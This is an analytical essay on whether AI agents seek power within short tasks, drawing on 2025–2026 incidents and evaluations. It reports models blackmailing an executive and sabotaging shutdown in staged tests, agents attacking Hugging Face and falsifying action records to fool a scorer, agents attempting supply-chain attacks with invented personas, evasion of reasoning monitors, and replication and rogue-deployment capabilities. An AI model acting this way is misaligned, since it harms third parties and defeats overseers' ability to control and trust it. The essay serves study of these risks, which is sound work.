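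If that aim was in a guide or a workflow, people could read and change it. If it was a tendency in the model's weights, every copy would share it, and dividing the work into smaller pieces would not remove it. Reviewers running on the same model might not object to it.

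## Whether agents seek power within short tasks

Extra access can help an agent with its current task, which gives it a reason to take that access now, even if it has no aims beyond the task. The view that short horizons keep the risk small depends on the assumption that power is useful only later.

Suppose a test gives an agent 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Working honestly, the agent passes with probability h. With access that nobody authorised, it would pass with probability a, but there is a probability c that somebody notices and fails it. Taking the access raises its expected score if:

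a × (1 − c) > h

The planning horizon doesn't appear in this formula. If h is 60 per cent and a is 90 per cent (invented numbers), taking the access is worthwhile whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in three. If the task is impossible without the access, h is 0, and any chance of success with it makes taking it worthwhile. Failing the agent for cheating wouldn't deter it, because it was going to fail anyway.

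When an agent takes access during a task, the danger depends partly on whether it keeps that access afterwards. In *task-bound acquisition*, the agent takes access because it helps with the present task, and has no reason to keep it after the task ends. In *lasting acquisition*, the agent keeps the access for later use. Both can do harm, but only lasting acquisition would let an agent build up power over time.

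### The staged tests of 2025

Until 2026, much of the evidence came from scenarios that researchers wrote. In a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

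Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

Critics called these scenes contrived. Anthropic's researchers conceded that theirs put all the important facts side by side and left the model few options besides blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

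o3 probably resisted shutdown to finish its work, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, rather than out of a survival instinct, as some people thought. When two Google DeepMind researchers changed the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority over the maths problems, o3 complied every time. But Palisade later reported that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when the instructions explicitly told them not to.

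### Seven hundred agents and a scorer

In July 2026, agents broke rules on a much larger scale, in a situation nobody had scripted. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they did not stay isolated. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

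About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The first agents to look for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so h in the formula was 0 for those tasks. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking into anything, and they could have passed by submitting those codes. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that OpenAI was also using a scorer to check how they had obtained the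 codes, so they spent days trying to fool it.

Agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. METR used AI to sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
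| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Getting their target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer in about 60 of them, and to find solutions or records in about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and it warns that GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them, often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about.

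Many agents wrote that hacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and METR found none that decided it was an intended part of the task, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the attack. One agent refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but, as far as METR knows, avoided deleting or restarting anything because of the ethical risk.

### When testers left the internet open

Anthropic disclosed its own case the same month. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left a testing environment connected to the internet. An agent told to break into computers may not realise it has reached the wrong ones, so this is weaker evidence of power-seeking than the Hugging Face attack.

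At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, some agents targeted people as well as machines. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

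AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. The software developer Simon Willison was not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks agents could attack, but not the permitted uses of the open internet. Some instructions also wrongly led agents to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

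AISI then built a simulation to measure how often this happens. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes challenges in which previous attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so the agents' actions had no real effects. A supply-chain attack means slipping malicious code into software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra got as far as trying to deliver the code in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

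Clearer instructions made this behaviour much less common. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked it, Astra acted against out-of-scope targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the testers added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82 per cent of its runs in these scenarios. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the reply was automated.

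The rates could be too low or too high. Many runs ended while Astra was still trying to set up a fake identity, so a longer test might have recorded more attacks. But Astra may also have noticed that it was in a simulation, and Souly and colleagues think this may have driven some of the behaviour. If Astra thought the maintainer it was deceiving was fictional, the deception is less alarming than if it thought the maintainer was a real person.

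OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in realistic browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take excessive access or get round controls. Both this result and AISI's can be right, because office tasks can usually be done in an authorised way, while AISI's scenarios made honest work look hopeless. Socket, a security company, complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out AISI's findings, although OpenAI included them in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

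The later GPT-6.2 Astra seems to be better at asking for permission before it acts, which is useful if somebody is there to answer. Zvi quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that the model scored 37.6 per cent on the alignment part of a test of professional work, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which it asked before acting.

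### What the agents gained and what stopped them

Three of these cases can be compared directly:

| Case | How long it lasted | What the agents gained | What remained when a run ended | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | About two and a half days | Private data, credentials and access to servers | Messages, files and credentials that other agents could use | Most runs stopped at once, and Hugging Face shut out the rest |
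| AISI's July test | 25 to 28 July | Fake accounts, but no approval for the malicious code | Accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used | AISI noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run |
| AISI's simulation | At most 200 turns per run | Nothing real | Nothing | The turn limit, or a simulated maintainer who refused |

Each of these efforts lasted less than a week. The Hugging Face attack was large mainly because so many agents took part. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that the state of California counts about 17,600 hostile actions in a lawsuit, or roughly 25 per agent. METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, even if it ran for a very long time, so a test of one agent's time horizon would have underestimated what they could do together.

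We know of no agent in either July case that gave up its access because it had finished. A large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but doesn't know why. When Hugging Face revoked the remaining credentials the next day, the agents METR quotes reacted mildly. One considered replacing an expired credential, found that it couldn't, and waited. Another told the others that the route was closed.

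Agents then went back to attacking OpenAI's own systems. By 13 July they had administrator credentials for an internal server, though METR isn't sure whether they used them. OpenAI says agents compromised more of its infrastructure between then and 19 July. METR's investigation didn't cover those six days, though they might provide the best evidence of whether the agents tried to keep the access they had gained.

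Other cases have since come to light. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Global News) reports on a September disclosure, and Help Net Security mentions an OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the four as critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

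According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. California's lawsuit alleges at least 80 at OpenAI alone. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety, Inc. Russia reports. We can't calculate a rate from either number without knowing how many runs there were, and a single OpenAI experiment involved tens of thousands of agents. Incidents are also sometimes discovered late, so nobody knows how many are missing from these counts.

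### Two readings of the same behaviour

Most of the people who ran these tests describe the behaviour as tied to the task. OpenAI said its models' actions were "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the evaluations (Hindustan Times, *'Significant loss of control'*). AISI likewise concluded that its agent was fundamentally trying to complete the task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish literally and ignores what the wisher meant. On this reading, the agents were reward hacking with unusually powerful tools, and clear rules, solvable tasks and better containment would prevent most of it.

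The agents' attempts at concealment support this reading. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's records showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent managed small falsifications. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

Others see the beginning of what the power-seeking argument predicted. In the same Hindustan Times article, Stuart Russell describes the events at OpenAI as a significant loss of control and says something similar could easily happen in financial markets. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. On this reading, it matters that agents with many different tasks converged on the same means, seeking credentials, computing resources and allies, and trying to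 hide what they had done. Omohundro and Bostrom expected this of agents with very different final goals, and these agents did it within a few days while pursuing only a test score.

A commenter on that post offered the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. But that also describes instrumental convergence. Stealing a credential to pass a test is both reward hacking and instrumental acquisition, so the two readings of what happened in July are much the same. They differ on whether the same agents would keep what they took once it no longer helped them pass.

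The ways agents helped one another are the hardest behavior to explain if each agent was pursuing only its own task. Many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own task. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One agent with a very large budget left worried about forfeiting its chance, but agreed to go ahead when the others urged it to.

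An agent that cared only about its own score would not normally do this, but there are mundane explanations. Many of the volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. One researcher also told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Neither explanation requires the agents to want lasting power, but both help explain how a project could outlast the agents working on it.

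After about ten hours, the agent that started the message board met a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and passed its project on by sending a file of findings. The new agent then directed hundreds of others. At AISI, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. Each agent's aim may have ended with its run, but the next agent had the same aim and started with what the last one had gained. As long as developers keep launching agents on the same task, task-bound acquisition can accumulate much as lasting acquisition does.

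Deleting the accumulated material doesn't necessarily stop this. Agents at OpenAI had used an earlier message board, which the company erased on 6 July when it moved to a fresh server. Two days later, new agents had built another. They could not have remembered the old board, so the tendency to build one presumably came from the models' training and the situation they were in.

In November, OpenAI disclosed a case from a few weeks earlier that looks less like an attempt to pass a test. Hindustan Times reports that an OpenAI agent, after its context was reset, wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The scripts could have given someone continuing access, but the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

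The evidence so far fits task-bound acquisition better, at least as an account of what individual agents were trying to do. But it refutes one version of the calm view, because present agents sometimes have a reason to take access that nobody gave them, and they act on it. They may still have no reason to keep that access.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

Researchers could test this by changing what the extra access is good for:

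| Situation | If acquisition is task-bound | If acquisition is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has extra access and then finishes the task | It ignores the access or gives it up | It keeps the access or hides it |
| Keeping the access lowers the agent's score | It gives the access up | It accepts the lower score |
| Later agents will have unrelated tasks | It leaves them nothing | It leaves them credentials or instructions |
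| An honest route is clearly open | It rarely takes extra access | It takes the access anyway |

The 2026 cases only partly cover these situations. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped before they could submit anything, so we don't know what they would have done after passing. They did accept lower scores, but to help others cheat rather than to keep access. They also helped agents with different tasks, though all the tasks belonged to one benchmark and the agents thought they faced the same scorer. The best evidence is about what agents do when they can complete a task honestly. OpenAI's office tests suggest that agents seldom take extra access when they don't need it, while AISI's runs on solvable tasks show that they sometimes do.

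Good behaviour in such tests would be hard to interpret, because an agent with lasting aims might give up its access if it suspects a test, and models are getting better at recognising tests. Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If an agent hid credentials after finishing its work, that would be strong evidence of lasting acquisition, but giving them up would be much weaker evidence against it.

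Studying how the behaviour arose in training would therefore help. METR's investigation didn't cover this, and its researchers couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't repeat the events with a solvable task or an honest description of the scorer. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked that outside investigators be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

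OpenAI has agreed to some of this. In November it announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, intermediate versions and training data. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Researchers could use the intermediate versions to see whether agents began to collect credentials when training rewarded them for passing tests that way. If they did, and stopped once training no longer rewarded it, the habit was probably tied to the task. A lasting aim would be a more likely explanation if they kept collecting credentials in work where this had never been rewarded.

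## What a lasting bid for power would require, and how close models are

The agents that attacked Hugging Face lost their access within days. To keep power for months, agents would need computing capacity and money that nobody could easily take away. They would also have to replace copies of themselves that people shut down, coordinate the copies, and change their plans as their opponents responded. Researchers have tested several of these abilities, but usually one at a time and in conditions much easier than those of a real bid for power.

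### Finding somewhere to run

A model can act only while a computer is running it. To keep running without permission, an agent could start extra agents on its developer's machines, but the developer could still switch everything off. The agent could instead copy the model's weights to machines elsewhere, out of the developer's reach. This would be harder, because it would have to steal a very large file that the developer has good reason to guard. OpenAI lists encryption of saved models and stricter isolation among its protections for GPT-6 Astra.

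AISI has tested skills that an agent would need to copy itself, such as getting computing power. The success rate in these tests rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. But the tests used controlled settings, and a real cloud company may ask for identification, question a payment, or close the account a week later.

An agent can also do well at separate tasks and still fail at the whole bid. If a bid had five necessary parts and an agent had an independent 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8 per cent of the time. But the best models have improved a lot since 2025, and an agent that fails at one part can often try again.

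Copies also cost money to run. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives the list price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $40 per million tokens of output. An agent that writes two million tokens a day (an invented figure) would cost about $2,400 a month, not counting the text it reads. A hundred copies would cost about $240,000 a month. Agents running on stolen weights would avoid the list price, but they would still need hardware and electricity.

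Customers pay these prices because they think the work is worth more, so capable agents could plausibly earn enough to keep running. The agents would have to find customers, collect payment and keep the money in an account that nobody froze. The agents in July didn't have to do any of this because they used access that other people were paying for.

### Breaking in

Hacking is another way to get computing power, and models are already very good at parts of it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes an AISI simulation of an attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 can complete the simulation, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI recorded 6 completions in 10 runs.

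Suppose the steps are independent and a single failure ends the run. An agent then needs about 98.4 per cent reliability per step to complete the simulation six times in ten. At the same rate, it would complete a month of expert work, or 167 hours, only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, which would raise this figure. But a company under attack can reset passwords and disconnect machines, and a longer intrusion gives its staff more chances to do so.

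Later models have found their own ways into well-defended software. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), GPT-6 Astra discovered unknown flaws in a browser with extra defences and combined them to escape its sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary account.

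GPT-6.2 Astra seems somewhat better still. OpenAI tested it on flaws in Chrome and V8, the browser's JavaScript engine, that had become public between June and August 2026. Infobae reports that it ran code of its choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, the new model exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. Zvi sees no improvement over GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's results.

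How reassuring this is depends on what the agent needs to break into. If it needs spare servers, it can choose badly protected ones, so its failure against the best defences may not matter. To copy its own weights, though, it has to get past whatever protections its developer uses.

### Surviving a shutdown

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, examined whether agents could keep running against a company's wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information. METR looked for signs that agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

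METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

By motive, METR did not necessarily mean a desire for lasting power. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

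Whether copies could outlast a shutdown effort depends on how quickly they spread and how quickly people remove them. If each copy starts b new ones per week and people then remove a share q of the total, the number of copies changes each week by a factor of:

(1 + b) × (1 − q)

Suppose 100 copies are running and each starts one more per week. If people remove 40 per cent of the copies every week, about 890 will be running after 12 weeks, compared with about seven if they remove 60 per cent. AISI's replication tests provide some evidence about how fast copies can start new ones, but the outcome also depends on the share removed, which nobody can measure without a real attempt to remove them.

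The formula overstates how hard the copies are to remove because it assumes that people have to remove them one by one. If all the copies depend on the same cloud account or stolen password, people can stop them all at once. Copies of stolen weights on many separate machines would be much harder to remove.

Slow detection gives the copies time to multiply. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* says that in each of the cases disclosed by early August, people took at least several days to notice the unwanted behaviour, and sometimes weeks or months. In the illustration, 100 copies would grow to 1,600 in four weeks if none were removed.

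### Working together for months

The July attack is the best evidence that agents can coordinate without being told to. But those agents had very similar tasks and mostly ran on the same model, so they had little to disagree about. A lasting bid for power would require a division of labour, in which some agents might have to earn money while others looked for new machines. All of them would have to agree on what to do when part of the plan failed. The 64 copies of Claude that translated Bun divided their work well, but Sumner's workflows determined what each copy did.

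Adapting for months may be harder, though some of the basic tools for it exist. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that GPT-6 Astra can save notes and retrieve information from earlier context windows during long programming sessions. OpenAI also says the model is better than its predecessor at keeping the original objective when a user changes the instructions partway through. But a rogue agent would have no helpful user, and its opponents would deliberately change its circumstances. Responding to them would take strategic judgment, which METR found to be a weakness of agents.

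A bid for power also takes calendar time. An agent may do a month of human labour in a few days, but it can't make its opponents respond sooner, and it has to pay for its servers every month. To stay in control of anything for half a year, it would have to cope with events it didn't choose throughout that time.

### Which judgments still rest on inability

Some official judgments about these risks still depend on what models can't do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that current AI systems lack the capabilities to operate outside anyone's control, though they are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. METR also found that agents couldn't protect a rogue deployment, but this is a narrower claim about inability, because METR thought they could plausibly start one.

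In several areas, OpenAI can no longer rely on its models lacking dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds for these capabilities. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at Critical could create unprecedented ones. Before deploying a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

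OpenAI classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. It is also the first model OpenAI has released at High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI systems. In the self-improvement tests, the model had to find out why real research experiments had failed, write faster code for OpenAI's chips, and train or improve small models. Zvi doubts that these tests give a complete picture, but thinks they are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model internally.

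The card for GPT-6.2 Astra describes two ways a research model could cause serious harm later. It could corrupt the research that OpenAI relies on, for instance by altering test results or misrepresenting an experiment. Or it could use its position to obtain credentials or model weights and run without authorisation. OpenAI doesn't argue that the model is incapable of either. It has strengthened the isolation of its research systems and, Infobae reports, built a central system called Control Room that monitors models' tasks and can stop them.

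Safeguards are less dependable than a model's inability to do something, because they can be bypassed. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way to get past the model's refusals on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer reports that AISI couldn't properly check the final version. Although the test covered misuse by people, it shows that confirming a safeguard works is much harder than confirming that a model is too weak to do something.

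OpenAI's April 2025 framework set no threshold for long-range autonomy or autonomous replication, the two abilities most specific to a lasting bid for power. OpenAI listed them separately as research topics because they didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. A model could therefore have improved greatly at both without triggering the framework's requirement for safeguards.

Anthropic's judgments have depended partly on how much AI speeds up its own research. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that had problems with its sample size and wording. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the research alone.

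In August, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Those tests therefore can't support a claim that the best models are still too weak.

### How long the limit might last

If the main protection is that models can't manage long projects, one can calculate how long it would last at the present pace. Suppose the 50 per cent time horizon is 40 hours, roughly what METR's November update implies, and doubles every 3.6 months. The wait until it reaches L hours is:

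months = 3.6 × log₂(L / 40)

A working month of 167 hours is about 7 months away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is about 20 months away. Counting from November 2026, that means mid-2027 and mid-2028. The results are very different if one starts from the work that agents do inside OpenAI:

| Starting point | Doubling time | Wait for a month of work | Wait for a year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
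| 40 hours at 50% success, METR's tests | 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 2 hours 13 minutes at 50%, OpenAI's work | 5 months | 31 months | 49 months |
| 16 minutes at 80%, OpenAI's work | 3.6 months | 33 months | 46 months |
| 16 minutes at 80%, OpenAI's work | 19 months | about 15 years | about 20 years |

The third row assumes that progress on real work is as fast as on METR's tests. The second and fourth rows use the slower rates calculated earlier from OpenAI's figures. The resulting waits range from short to very long, so the table is more useful for showing what the disagreement is about than for predicting a date.

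Even the starting values are uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that its horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would take more than 16 months to grow from the lower figure to the higher one. If the higher figure is right, the model could already do more than a month of work.

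Claude Mythos Preview raised a similar problem. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's gain on a general capabilities index into a time horizon and got 87 hours. METR's estimate was roughly 16 hours, at the limit of its tests. The difference equals almost nine months of progress.

The pace could also change. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the 20-month wait in the first row would shrink to about 16 months. If each took 10 per cent longer, it would grow to about 26.

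A 50 per cent horizon of a month would not be a special threshold, since models would still fail at half of month-long tasks. But a bid for power doesn't have to be reliable to be dangerous. If 20 agents each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88 per cent. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because they would have much in common and the first failure would probably warn people about the rest.

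We can therefore use the extrapolation to estimate how long one source of reassurance might last if nothing changed. It doesn't account for whether agents would want lasting power or how hard people would work to stop them.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The main reason to expect the pace to change is that AI now helps build AI. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff.

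Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the result Zvi quotes, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress on this index as in the previous two. Taking everything into account, METR put the present pace at around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

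METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, though it considers this share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). So far, AI has mostly assisted researchers and has not done the research alone. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

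Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Their answers may still be compatible with a doubling overall. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

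Estimates of the acceleration from other sources are a little lower than METR's:

| Estimate | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private figures | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's November index result | 1.9 times |
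| Ord's reading of the same scores | 1.4 times |

In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Rodriguez says the strongest objection she has seen comes from Ord, who argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models. Such runs usually bring a one-off jump in scores. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. If 5 of the 19 points came from the jump, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. This adjustment is fair only if the earlier years had no similar jumps, or if one removes those as well.

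Zvi also allows some chance that part of the change reflects Anthropic catching up with its rivals, since it used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index and the two were about level by November. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the idea with public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's finding but was convinced by it.

Progress can also speed up without AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to models that reason before they answer. METR warns that its index covers work that is easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would exaggerate the acceleration. But the index could also miss real gains. Rodriguez points out that mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

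Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic removed from the roughly 100-page report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also refused a small number of requests for data. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. METR says the removed evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's team was not unanimous.

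The 3.6-month doubling time comes from recent models and may already include much of the acceleration, so dividing the waits in the earlier table by 1.9, which would cut the 20 months to about 11, could count much of it twice. The greater concern is that the pace keeps rising. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this because its view changed several times during the study. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris now puts the chance that a company will build superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

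The study also shows how quickly an inability argument can go out of date. Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any it had released, and it finished training the latest only in September or October. Tests of public models can't show what these internal models are unable to do, and the internal models are the ones working inside the company, where a rogue deployment would be easiest to start.

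Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then, it planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that it had not reached the threshold, but METR thought the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In November, Anthropic said in a filing for its public share sale that it had crossed the threshold and was evaluating the implications.
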